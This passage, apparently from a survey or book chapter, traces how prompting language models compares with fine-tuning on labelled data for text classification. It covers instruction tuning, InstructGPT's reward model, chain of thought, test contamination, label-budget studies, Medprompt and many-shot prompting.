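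PET averaged 74.0 on SuperGLUE, and a version that repeats the labelling over several rounds averaged 75.4. Training took several hours on one graphics processor. The best model trained on the full training sets scored higher, at 89.3.

The results also cast some doubt on Brown and colleagues' explanation for WiC. PET used ALBERT, which reads in both directions, yet it scored 50.7% on that task, while the best fully trained model got 76.9%. This suggests that a few dozen examples were too few for the task, whichever direction the model read in.

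In July 2021 a survey by Pengfei Liu and colleagues named this line of work "pre-train, prompt, and predict" and presented it as a new period following that of pre-training and fine-tuning. The new period included methods like PET, which still involve training. At that point a company with a graphics processor and a few dozen labelled examples could reasonably have preferred PET to GPT-3.

### Training models to follow instructions

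GPT-3 had another drawback, which test scores don't fully show. It continued text, and on the web an instruction is often followed by something other than its result. Users therefore had to write the start of a document in which the answer would naturally come next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples based on what OpenAI's customers sent. To simplify a passage, a GPT-3 user wrote that a second grader had asked what it meant, pasted it in, and added a line beginning "I rephrased it for him". With the later models, the user could write "Summarize this for a second-grade student".

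The improvement came from instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google gathered 62 existing datasets covering 12 types of task, such as translation and sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned an example into an instruction and a response. They fine-tuned a model with 137 billion weights on the mixture, using at most 30,000 examples from each dataset, and called the result FLAN.

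"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether FLAN could follow instructions for new kinds of task. For each type of task it tested, the paper trained the model only on datasets of other types, then measured how well it did on the type left out.

When neither model was given examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 of them, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples. However, these counts use whichever prompt template scored best on labelled development data, so choosing the wording still required labels.

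A model trained on the same data without the instructions did much worse on new tasks, so the improvement didn't come only from extra practice. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. It also did little for tasks that already looked like ordinary text, such as finishing an incomplete sentence, where an instruction adds almost nothing.

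A month later, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, reported similar results with T0, which had only 11 billion weights. They asked other researchers for prompts, and 36 people contributed. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it hadn't trained on. The comparison was stricter than FLAN's because it used T0's median score across all the prompt wordings, not its best. Training on more wordings of each task also made T0 less sensitive to how a new prompt was worded. Since 11 billion isn't much more than 8 billion, the size a model needs seems to depend on the model and how it was pre-trained.

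FLAN and T0 both reused datasets that annotators had labelled so that researchers could train a separate model on each. Researchers now used these datasets together to train one model to follow instructions in general.

### InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI collected new data for InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues describe. The company hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and trained the model in three stages.

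In the first stage, contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The training set had 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of these and customers wrote 1,430. There were fewer distinct instructions, because the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by attaching different sets of worked examples to it.

In the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of 33,207 prompts. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs to learn from and ranking nine gives 36, so the total was somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and produces a score r(x, y). For each pair, with y₁ the response that the contractor preferred, training reduces

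loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, σ(1) = 0.73, so the reward model assigns a 73% probability to the contractor's choice, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training corrects the two scores more strongly.

The third stage used 31,144 customer prompts and no human labels. The model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score if the model drifted too far from its first-stage version, since it might otherwise learn to write odd responses that the reward model overrated.

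Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Assuming 50% agreement by chance, that is a kappa of about 0.45, well below the 0.67 that many annotation projects treated as a minimum. The reward model could still learn from these judgements, perhaps because there were so many and much of the disagreement was random.

Contractors then compared responses to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When a task required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

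GPT-3 does better with a good prompt, so two InstructGPT researchers held a contest, spending an hour each, to find the best opening text for it. Even when GPT-3 was given the winning text, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those from versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 data, 78% and 79% of the time respectively. Each of those versions was trained on about a million examples. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on far fewer demonstrations and rankings, but they were much closer to what customers asked for.

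The judges were mostly the people whose preferences had shaped the model, which might have inflated the results. But contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. People's preferences also don't measure accuracy on a sorting task, which is a bigger problem for the routing company. The reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, until the researchers mixed some ordinary pre-training back in. FLAN and T0 are better evidence that an instruction could be enough for classification.

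All three projects made a suitable response much more likely to follow an instruction than it had been after pre-training, so the company's prompt no longer had to look like a web page. This required labels, which the developer paid for once for all its users. Demand from developers for such data later grew into a large market.

### Writing out the reasoning

Larger models and instruction tuning helped less with problems that take several steps. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 maths problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. People wrote the problems and a worked solution for each. About 7,500 were for training and 1,000 for testing.

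Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the worked solutions. The results were poor, and by extending the trend they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ weights, over 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, to solve 80% of the problems.

Training a second model, called a verifier, improved the results. The fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and each solution was marked by whether its final answer was right. The verifier learned to predict those marks. For each test problem, GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. This system solved 55% of the test problems.

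Three months later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, solved 56.9% of the problems with eight examples in the prompt and no training for the task. PaLM solved only 17.9% when each example contained just a question and its answer. To get the higher score, the researchers added a few sentences of working to each example, and PaLM then wrote out its own working before answering. They called this working a chain of thought.

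"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) includes a question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. Asked for the answer directly, a model gave 27. When the prompt included examples worked out step by step, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and then that 3 + 6 = 9. Once the model has written the 3, it can use that number to predict the next step, so it doesn't have to get from the question to the answer in one go.

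Wei and colleagues checked other explanations. To test whether the model simply benefited from more calculation before it answered, they had it write a row of dots in place of the working. This did no better than ordinary prompting. Putting the working after the answer did no better either, though it should have helped if the extra text only reminded the model of relevant facts.

PaLM's 56.9% with prompting and the verifier system's 55% were effectively tied, since the difference is about 19 problems in 1,000. PaLM was also three times the size of GPT-3, which the verifier system used. With the same eight examples, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 scored 46.9%, below the verifier system, although Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, scored 63.1%. But the verifier system needed thousands of written solutions, a second trained model and 100 attempts at each question, while prompting needed eight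 solutions that one of the researchers wrote.

Chain-of-thought prompting didn't help with every model or task. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and the version of PaLM with 8 billion weights did slightly worse with a chain of thought than without one. The technique brought little or no gain on problems with a single step. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, it lowered GPT-3's score from 79.5% to 73.5%. The routing company would probably have gained little from it in 2022, except perhaps on messages that raised several issues at once.

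The estimate of 10¹⁶ weights did not last long. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion weights that solved 81.5% of the test problems with the help of its own verifier. The model was trained on problems and solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote when prompted. Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning without being shown how, and GSM8K is now too easy to distinguish the leading models.

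### Had the models already seen the tests?

A model trained on most of the public web may also have been trained on the questions used to test it. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the tests from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left many of them in, and when they discovered the bug, training the model again was too expensive.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, measured how much overlap between the tests and the training data affected the model's scores. It compared the score on each full test with the score on a clean version, which left out every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. In a quarter of the tests this removed more than half the questions, but most scores hardly changed. For three reading tests, the passages were in the training data but the questions and answers weren't.

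Some results looked suspicious. The training data contained 132 of the 273 puzzles in the Winograd test of pronouns, and GPT-3 did 2.6% worse on a clean version that left them out. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it did 3 points worse on the clean version. But a model 25 times smaller, which could memorise much less, had a similar drop on PIQA, so the removed questions may just have been easier. Brown and colleagues admit that the method could also hide the effect of memorising if the clean questions happened to be easier.

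This check covers only the test questions themselves. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) raise the wider worry that pre-training may have included other examples of the same task, with answers. The model would then have had training data after all, and its scores wouldn't really be zero-shot or few-shot. Li and Flanigan tested GPT-3 models and several open ones on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected, controlling for difficulty. The models did surprisingly well on the older datasets. On classification tasks with no possibility of contamination, the models rarely did significantly better than always guessing the most common label.

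This finding is serious because, if it held for all new tasks, the routing company's prompt wouldn't have worked on those models. However, the examples that Li and Flanigan count as contamination are close to what Radford and colleagues gave as the reason prompting should work. They expected a model to learn tasks from demonstrations that people had already put on the web, and printed some that they found, such as sentences that quote a French phrase and then translate it. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites are lists of trivia questions and answers, which amount to labelled data for answering trivia. This may be part of why GPT-3 did well on TriviaQA.

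A high score on a familiar task can be accurate and still be a poor guide to performance on an unfamiliar one. Many people complain about bills online, and a model trained on those complaints can help a company sort its billing messages. But nobody has published messages sorted by the company's own returns codes, so a benchmark score is weak evidence of how well the model would apply them.

Kossen and colleagues used private messages that could not have been in any model's training data. Nearly all their models did better than chance at telling the two writers apart, so Li and Flanigan's result can't hold for every uncontaminated classification task. InstructGPT's test prompts also had no published answers to memorise, because they came from customers, but the result showed that people preferred its outputs to GPT-3's, not how accurate they were.

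Contamination is also a poor explanation for the gain from chain of thought. PaLM answered the same GSM8K questions with and without chain of thought, and if it had memorised the answers, it should have been able to give them without the working. This makes the comparison more trustworthy than the zero-shot classification scores of 2020 and 2021.

### ChatGPT, and why 2022

In October 2022 prompting was still something of a craft. *A Complete Introduction to Prompt Engineering For Large Language Models* (2022), a blog post by a developer of AI image and video tools, describes it as a new paradigm that could replace the "carefully curated, labelled training set" of earlier decades. The post is enthusiastic, but much of it is advice on working around models' flaws. It recommends good grammar, because models tend to continue in the style of the prompt, and asking for one item many times instead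 of a list, because models can get stuck repeating themselves when writing lists. It warns that changing the order of the examples can reduce a model's performance from near the best known score to the level of random guessing. The author concedes that prompting "may seem a bit like pseudo-science" and wonders whether better models will make the skill obsolete.

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where people could talk to a model trained in much the same way as InstructGPT. The methods were mostly not new, but the release let anyone type an instruction and see the response. Until then, the people writing prompts had largely been developers and researchers.

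The year 2022 is a fair date for the shift. The chain-of-thought results came out in January, the InstructGPT paper in March and ChatGPT in November. At the start of the year, people usually had to find examples and a clever format to get good results from a model, but by the end of it a plain request was often enough.

The 2022 date oversimplifies the shift in other ways. GPT-2 did tasks from prompts in 2019, and GPT-3 matched a fine-tuned BERT on SuperGLUE in 2020. None of the results from 2022 showed prompted models overtaking the best fine-tuned ones at classification in general. Most early prompting also didn't replace an annotation pipeline. Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' prompts by purpose and found that 57% asked the model to write something or brainstorm, while only 3.5% were for classification. Few companies had ever built a labelled dataset for writing or brainstorming.

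## How many labelled examples does it take to beat a prompt?

At the end of 2022, a model fine-tuned on enough labelled data was usually still more accurate at classification than a prompted one. The amount needed matters a lot in practice, because almost any team can afford to label 50 examples but hardly any can afford to label 50,000.

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, made a well-known attempt to measure a prompt in labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a BERT-like model with 355 million weights, in two ways. The first was the routing company's method from 2019, with a new classification layer. The second used a prompt with a blank and trained the model to put the right word in it. In a test called BoolQ, for example, the model reads a passage about posthumous marriage, then the question "can u marry a dead person in france?", then a blank. "Yes"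 stands for true and "No" for false. (The answer is yes.)

They trained both versions on 10 examples, then 15, 20, 32 and so on, up to the full training set. Fine-tuning on so little data gives erratic results, so they did four runs at every size and used the best. Across eight tasks, this took 1,892 runs.

Each version then has a learning curve, which plots its accuracy against the number of labels. Le Scao and Rush took the band of accuracies that both curves reach and measured the area between the curves inside it. Dividing that area by the height of the band gives the average number of labels that the prompt saves, or its data advantage:

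advantage = 1 / (a₂ − a₁) × ∫ [n_layer(a) − n_prompt(a)] da

The integral runs from a₁ to a₂, the lowest and highest accuracies in the band, and n(a) is the number of labels that a version needs to reach accuracy a. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Accuracy | Labels needed with a new layer | Labels needed with a prompt | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
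| 80% | 800 | 400 | 400 |

Between 70% and 75%, the average saving is 150 labels, so the area is 5 × 150 = 750. Between 75% and 80%, the area is 5 × 300 = 1,500. Dividing the total area of 2,250 by the height of 10 points gives an advantage of 225 labels.

These are the real results, with the uncertainty that Le Scao and Rush estimated from their repeated runs:

| Task | Data advantage of the prompt |
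|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 ± 536 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 752 ± 46 |
| MultiRC (multiple-choice questions on a passage) | 384 ± 378 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 288 ± 242 |
| RTE (a smaller test like MNLI) | 282 ± 34 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 281 ± 137 |
| CB (another small test like MNLI) | 90 ± 2 |
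| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | −424 ± 74 |

On WiC the prompt hurt performance. GPT-3 and Schick and Schütze's small model both scored about 50% on this task, so it seems poorly suited to prompts of this kind.

Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned both versions on labelled data, so these figures don't measure how well a prompt works on its own. The 3,506 for MNLI means that fine-tuning with a prompt needed about 3,500 fewer labels, on average, to reach the same accuracy as fine-tuning with a new layer. The average also hides how much the saving can vary with the accuracy level. In the invented example, the prompt saves 100 labels at 70% accuracy and 400 at 80%.

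The saving in labels didn't always depend on the meaning of the answer words. As a control, Le Scao and Rush replaced answers such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, so the model had to learn from the labels what each name stood for. On MNLI, prompting still saved 3,355 labels, nearly all of its original advantage, which suggests that most of the benefit came from posing the task as a blank to fill. On CB, which has only about 250 training examples, it saved just 12 labels instead of 90. The model needed the meaning of words like "yes" when it had so few labels, but not when it had thousands.

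### Counting labels against a model with no training on the task

Measuring how many labelled examples it takes to beat a prompt requires keeping the prompted model fixed and training a second model on increasing numbers of labels until it outperforms the prompted model. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) did this with Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026.

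Jev is a typed decision model. The user sends it a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and it returns a probability for each answer without generating any text. It works much like the routing company's prompt, but nobody has to extract "billing" from the output or discard the probability assigned to words not on the list. TypeSafe, the company that sells Jev, hasn't published its design. Iqbal and colleagues gave Jev a short name and a one-sentence description for each category, and no examples.

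The study used five public datasets. Two contain requests to digital assistants, sorted by what the user wants (CLINC150, with 150 categories, and HWU64, with 64). The others contain financial news sorted by sentiment, social media posts sorted into hateful, offensive and neither (HateXplain), and questions sorted by the type of answer they call for (TREC-6). The main trained model was DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder classifier of the BERT family. It was trained on 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and, where the dataset was large enough, 5,000 labelled examples, with five different samples at each size, and then on all the training data.

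The models' scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A "point" below means 0.01 on this scale. DeBERTa counted as overtaking Jev at the smallest number of labels for which the whole 95% confidence interval for its lead was above zero.

| Dataset | Categories | Jev | DeBERTa, all labels | Labels DeBERTa needed to overtake Jev |
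|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 3 | 0.514 | 0.703 | 100 to 250 |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 0.752 | 0.870 | 250 to 500 |
| TREC-6 | 6 | 0.922 | 0.971 | 1,000 to 2,500 |
| HWU64 | 64 | 0.908 | 0.939 | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 0.978 | 0.980 | not clearly reached with 14,939 |

The number of labels needed to beat a prompt ranges from about a hundred to more than anyone had, partly because tasks differ in how many categories they have. With 2,500 labels, there are 833 examples per category for a task with three categories, but only 17 for a task with 150. With 100 labels, 50 of the CLINC150 categories had no examples, and DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev.

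The other part is how much room Jev leaves for improvement, since a score of 0.514 is easier to improve on than 0.978. Jev's trouble with HateXplain seems to be in deciding what counts as hate speech. On average, it and two similar models gave "hate speech" a probability of between 44% and 58%, while annotators had used that label for 31% of the posts. Reasonable people differ over when an insult becomes hateful, and a couple of hundred labels conveyed these annotators' standard better than a one-sentence description did. By contrast, most people would agree that somebody who asks for a 7 a.m. alarm wants to set an alarm. This explanation is a guess, since the datasets differ in other ways, but it fits much of the evidence below.

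The number of labels needed also depends on what you train. Iqbal and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights. With 100 labels, the adapted model scored 7.0 points above Jev on HateXplain and 8.5 points above it on financial sentiment. It overtook Jev on TREC-6 and HWU64 between 500 and 2,500 labels. On CLINC150 it was 0.4 points ahead at 2,500 labels, which is nearly a tie. The language model could do all these tasks to some extent before training, so it didn't have to learn each category from its few examples. With 100 labels on CLINC150, it was only 2.6 points below Jev.

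There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- The correct answer was always on the list, and the list never had more than 22 options. For the two assistant datasets, Iqbal and colleagues divided the categories into fixed groups and always offered the right group. A real system would have to find the group first. When they tried this with a simple trained model, it picked the wrong group for 6% to 7% of requests, and every system lost 5 or 6 points of accuracy.
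- The budgets leave out some labels. At every size, the trained models also used a separate labelled set of between 498 and 2,994 examples to choose settings and decide which version to keep. Iqbal and colleagues later repeated the experiment with those labels counted in the budget. DeBERTa overtook Jev at the same budgets as before, but its score on financial sentiment with 100 labels fell from 64 to 51. The adapter no longer overtook Jev on CLINC150.
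- The datasets are public, so Jev may have seen them in training, which would make it look better than it is on new tasks.
- The study included no leading generative models.

The last of these matters most to anyone applying the numbers to prompting in general. Jev looks like a reasonable stand-in for a cheap language model. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated seven published political-science studies with Jev, OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Jev was roughly as good as the other two overall, but not on every task. When deciding whether tweets from 2023 were about content moderation, Jev agreed with trained annotators 76.2% of the time, while Luna agreed with them 84.2% of the time. A trained model would presumably need more labels to beat Luna at that task than to beat Jev.

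Beating a small model would take fewer labelled examples. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, tested 38 models on 22 classification datasets without training them on any of the tasks. Language models with 4 to 12 billion weights averaged at most 0.67 macro-F1. The highest-scoring model, at 0.72, was a reranker, a model built to judge how well a document matches a search query.

The routing company has eight departments, which makes it most similar to TREC-6, so an encoder classifier trained on its 4,000 labels would probably have beaten Jev. A few hundred labels might be enough if its guidelines contain many odd conventions.

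### Against models trained on everything available

Most academic comparisons train on the full training set, the most favourable case for training, and don't measure how performance changes with fewer examples. In 2024 Bucher and Martini reported that small models fine-tuned on data from the application beat GPT-4 and Claude on every classification task they tried, with the larger models prompted without examples. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues point out in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) that studies from this period mostly used a single prompt. The prompted models are also long out of date.

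Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, ran a more recent version. He fine-tuned BERT and two of its relatives on four standard datasets and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each prompted with and without examples. These are the best macro-F1 scores on each side, in per cent:

| Dataset | Training labels | Best encoder classifier | Best prompted model |
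|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 categories) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (phrases from reviews, 2) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| AG News (news topics, 4) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia (types of encyclopedia entry, 14) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

Claude was the best prompted model on all four datasets. It beat the encoder on film reviews, tied with it on phrases, and lost to it on the other two. The encoder won by 0.6 points on DBPedia using 560,000 labels, which would cost $168,000 at the routing company's price of thirty cents each.

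AG News is the clearest win for training. Its four categories are world, sports, business, and science and technology, and many stories could go in two of them. A story about Microsoft's profits, for example, could be business or technology. The "correct" label depends on the habits of whoever sorted the stories, which a model can learn from 120,000 labelled examples. After five years of progress, language models still can't guess those habits. Putting examples in the prompt didn't teach them either, since it raised GPT-4o's score from 87.9% to 89.7% but lowered Claude's from 91.4% to 90.6%. However, Valdes Gonzalez used one fixed prompt template, and the models answered with only a label, without reasoning. A page of guidelines on borderline stories might have closed some of the gap.

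The same issue comes up, with larger gaps, in the coding of terrorist attacks. The Global Terrorism Database sorts incidents into nine types, such as bombing, kidnapping and hijacking. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, compared models trained on 170,623 incidents from before 2017 with six prompted models, using a sample of 2,000 later incidents:

| Model | Trained on the task? | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
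|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT (a BERT pre-trained on texts about conflict) | yes | 79.7% | 0.708 |
| ModernBERT (a newer general encoder) | yes | 75.8% | 0.580 |
| ConflLlama (a language model with 8 billion weights) | yes | 72.9% | 0.610 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 65.9% | 0.602 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 61.0% | 0.526 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no | 56.5% | 0.492 |
| Three small open models | no | 31.1% to 51.9% | 0.214 to 0.371 |

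The weakest trained model beat the best prompted one by seven points on accuracy, but Gemini scored slightly higher than the trained ModernBERT on macro-F1. Meher's conclusion that no prompted model matched any of the trained ones is therefore right for accuracy but not for macro-F1. Macro-F1 gives more weight to rare types of attack, and even a huge training set may contain few of those. Only 613 of the training incidents were hijackings, and ModernBERT's F1 for hijackings was 0.37 on the full test set.

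The prompt was also minimal, listing the names of the nine types and asking for probabilities, with no definitions, examples or reasoning. The database has a detailed codebook, which Denney and DiGiuseppe reproduce. It classifies a bomb meant for a particular politician as assassination, not bombing. A thrown grenade can count as an armed assault. So can the killing of a police officer, unless the attackers singled out a prominent one. Nobody could work these rules out from the names. The trained models could infer them from 170,623 incidents that coders had sorted by the codebook. The prompted models had neither the examples nor the codebook, so it is a bit unfair to blame them for misclassifying incidents.

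Meher accepts that a better prompt would probably help but argues that writing and checking one could take as long as fine-tuning. This argument is fair if the labels already exist, but Denney and DiGiuseppe note that researchers starting a new task will rarely have a labelled training set.

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. When Denney and DiGiuseppe gave models only the category names, GPT-6 Luna scored 70.9% and Jev scored 71.5%, both still below the trained ConfliBERT. Part of the apparent improvement since Meher's test may come from easier scoring. Denney and DiGiuseppe compared a model's top choice with the first attack type on record, while Meher's accuracy figure required a model to get every type right when an incident had several. A category name alone can also convey very little. In another of their tests, Denney and DiGiuseppe asked Qwen3.8-27B which of 322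 BBC articles were about conflict, and it found only 6 of the 53 that human coders had marked.

All these comparisons use different models for training and prompting, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from training. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the same open language models before and after LoRA training on a threat-classification task. Training raised macro-F1 by 20 to 35 points, and each run took about an hour at most. Even so, the best trained model scored only 0.574 out of a possible 1.

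#### Emotions

Piccolo and colleagues found no such gap when the task was to sort social media posts into joy, sadness, anger and fear. They fine-tuned multilingual encoders on each of ten datasets in five languages. The better encoder had an average macro-F1 of 0.717, compared with 0.708 for Jev, 0.706 for GPT-6 Luna, and 0.707 for OpenAI Decisions, a service that makes Luna return probabilities over fixed options, as Jev does.

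Piccolo and colleagues don't call this a tie, because their test sets were too small to rule out a real deficit of 4 or 5 points for the prompted systems. Results on individual datasets also differed greatly from the average. On GoEmotions, which has 24,802 training texts from Reddit, the encoders won by 17 to 22 points. On BRIGHTER, a German dataset with 1,388 training texts, the prompted systems won by 13 to 16. For a dataset outside the study, the estimated range for Jev went from 22 points worse than a fine-tuned encoder to 20 points better. That range is too wide to predict which approach will win on a new emotion dataset, so you would have to test both.

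The advantage of training tended to grow with the number of labels, as you would expect from the learning curves, but that trend depends heavily on GoEmotions.

The evidence is firmer that fine-tuned models can do poorly on a new dataset. When Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders on one emotion dataset and tested them on another, one lost 16 points on average and the other lost 10. They then scored 15 and 8 points below the prompted systems, respectively. This is close to what Brown and colleagues feared in 2020, that fine-tuned models would learn the peculiarities of their training data. If the routing company buys a firm in another country, its old labels may not be much use for the new customers' messages.

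Stronger models and fuller prompts might change these results. Piccolo and colleagues used four wordings of a short question, with no examples and with Luna's reasoning turned off. Luna is a cheap model, as were most of those that Meher and Denney and DiGiuseppe tested. None of these studies gave one of the best models of late 2026 the full annotation guidelines, a few dozen difficult examples and time to reason. That would probably improve results where the guidelines explain the labels, as with the terrorism codebook, but it's harder to see how it would help where annotators followed a habit that nobody wrote down.

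### Medical exams

The best-known result on the other side comes from medicine. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model fine-tuned for medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Many people assumed that a specialist subject needed a model trained for it.

Later that year, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4, a general model, and an elaborate prompting method called Medprompt. The paper's title, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, puts the issue well. With a plain prompt GPT-4 had scored about 82%, and Medprompt added the rest in three ways:

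1. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning for the questions in the MedQA training set. The researchers kept the reasoning only where it ended in the correct answer.
2. For each new question, the system found the five most similar training questions and put them in the prompt, along with that reasoning.
3. The system asked GPT-4 the question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer.

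Medprompt drew on a training set of about 10,000 questions with correct answers, putting a handful in each prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them. It therefore doesn't show that prompting makes labelled data unnecessary, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Comparing GPT-4 using Medprompt with Med-PaLM 2 also doesn't separate the effect of prompting from that of fine-tuning, because the two started from different models. A GPT-4 fine-tuned on medicine might have beaten both.

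In 2024 Nori and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It scored about 96% on MedQA with a simple prompt and no examples, and adding examples made it do worse. Within about a year, a better general model had overtaken both the fine-tuned specialist and the clever prompt.

Prompts won here because a medical question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who marks the exam, and the facts needed to find it are in thousands of textbooks and papers. A model can get better at such questions by knowing more and reasoning better. Prompts lost on terrorist attacks because the correct label depends on the dataset's own definitions, and a model can't work out from general knowledge or reasoning that a thrown grenade doesn't count as a bombing.

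### Should the labels go in the weights or in the prompt?

Suppose the routing company has 100 labelled messages. It could train an adapter on them, which worked well for Iqbal and colleagues on the tasks with three categories, or paste them into the prompt, which they didn't try. Other researchers have compared the two methods using the same labels, and which one works better has changed as models have improved.

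In 2022, labelled examples worked better as training data than in a prompt. Haokun Liu, Derek Tam and colleagues developed a method called T-Few, which starts from T0, the instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights. It keeps those weights fixed and trains a small set of multipliers that turn parts of the model's internal activity up or down. There are about 0.01% as many multipliers as weights. On tasks that T0 hadn't trained on, T-Few averaged 72.4% with a few dozen labels per task. GPT-3, with 16 times as many weights and a similar number of examples in its prompt, averaged 66.6%. T0 had scored about the same as GPT-3 without seeing any examples, so T-Few's whole lead came from training on the labels.

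T-Few scored 75.8% on RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each, against 62.7% for GPT-3 and 73.5% for a human baseline. Once trained, it needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's computing for each answer, mostly because it was smaller and didn't have to process the examples again every time.

GPT-3 had little room for examples and hadn't been trained to follow instructions. By 2024 some models could take in a million tokens, enough for thousands of short examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Rishabh Agarwal, Avi Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind filled the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro with hundreds or thousands of examples. On many tasks, its scores kept rising well past the handful of examples people normally used. For translation into languages with little text online, prompting did about as well as fine-tuning on the same data.

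They also tried reversing the labels on financial sentiment examples, and with hundreds of examples, Gemini's accuracy came close to its accuracy on normal labels. This doesn't strictly conflict with what Kossen and colleagues found, because they measured confidence, but it suggests that a long enough prompt can teach a model an arbitrary convention. If so, the routing company could paste all its old labelled messages into the prompt and skip the training.

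Amanda Bertsch and colleagues found a limit to this in another 2024 study, *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. On classification tasks with many categories, performance kept improving as prompts grew to include thousands of labelled examples. Fine-tuning needed more data to work well, but with enough of it could overtake prompting. Iqbal and colleagues measured the same crossover using prompts without labelled examples.

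A prompt that long is also expensive, because 2,000 examples at 40 tokens each would add 80,000 tokens to every complaint the company sorts. Picking only the few most similar examples, as Medprompt does, avoids most of that expense. Bertsch and colleagues found that this selection helped a lot with short prompts but less as the prompts grew.

Besides accuracy on more of the same kind of data, it matters what a model can work out from the information it is given. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on this, using invented facts that the model couldn't already know. For example, a text might say that one made-up creature is more dangerous than another, and the test might ask which of the two is *less* dangerous. With the texts in its prompt, Gemini 1.5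 Flash got nearly all such reversals right. After fine-tuning on the same texts, it mostly failed, because it had learned the statement in one direction only. Prompting also did better on simple chains of logic, though fine-tuning did better in some other cases.

Lampinen and colleagues found a partial fix. They put the training texts in a prompt, asked the model to write out what followed from them, and added those inferences to the training data. Models fine-tuned on the larger set generalised much better, sometimes better than models given the texts in a prompt.

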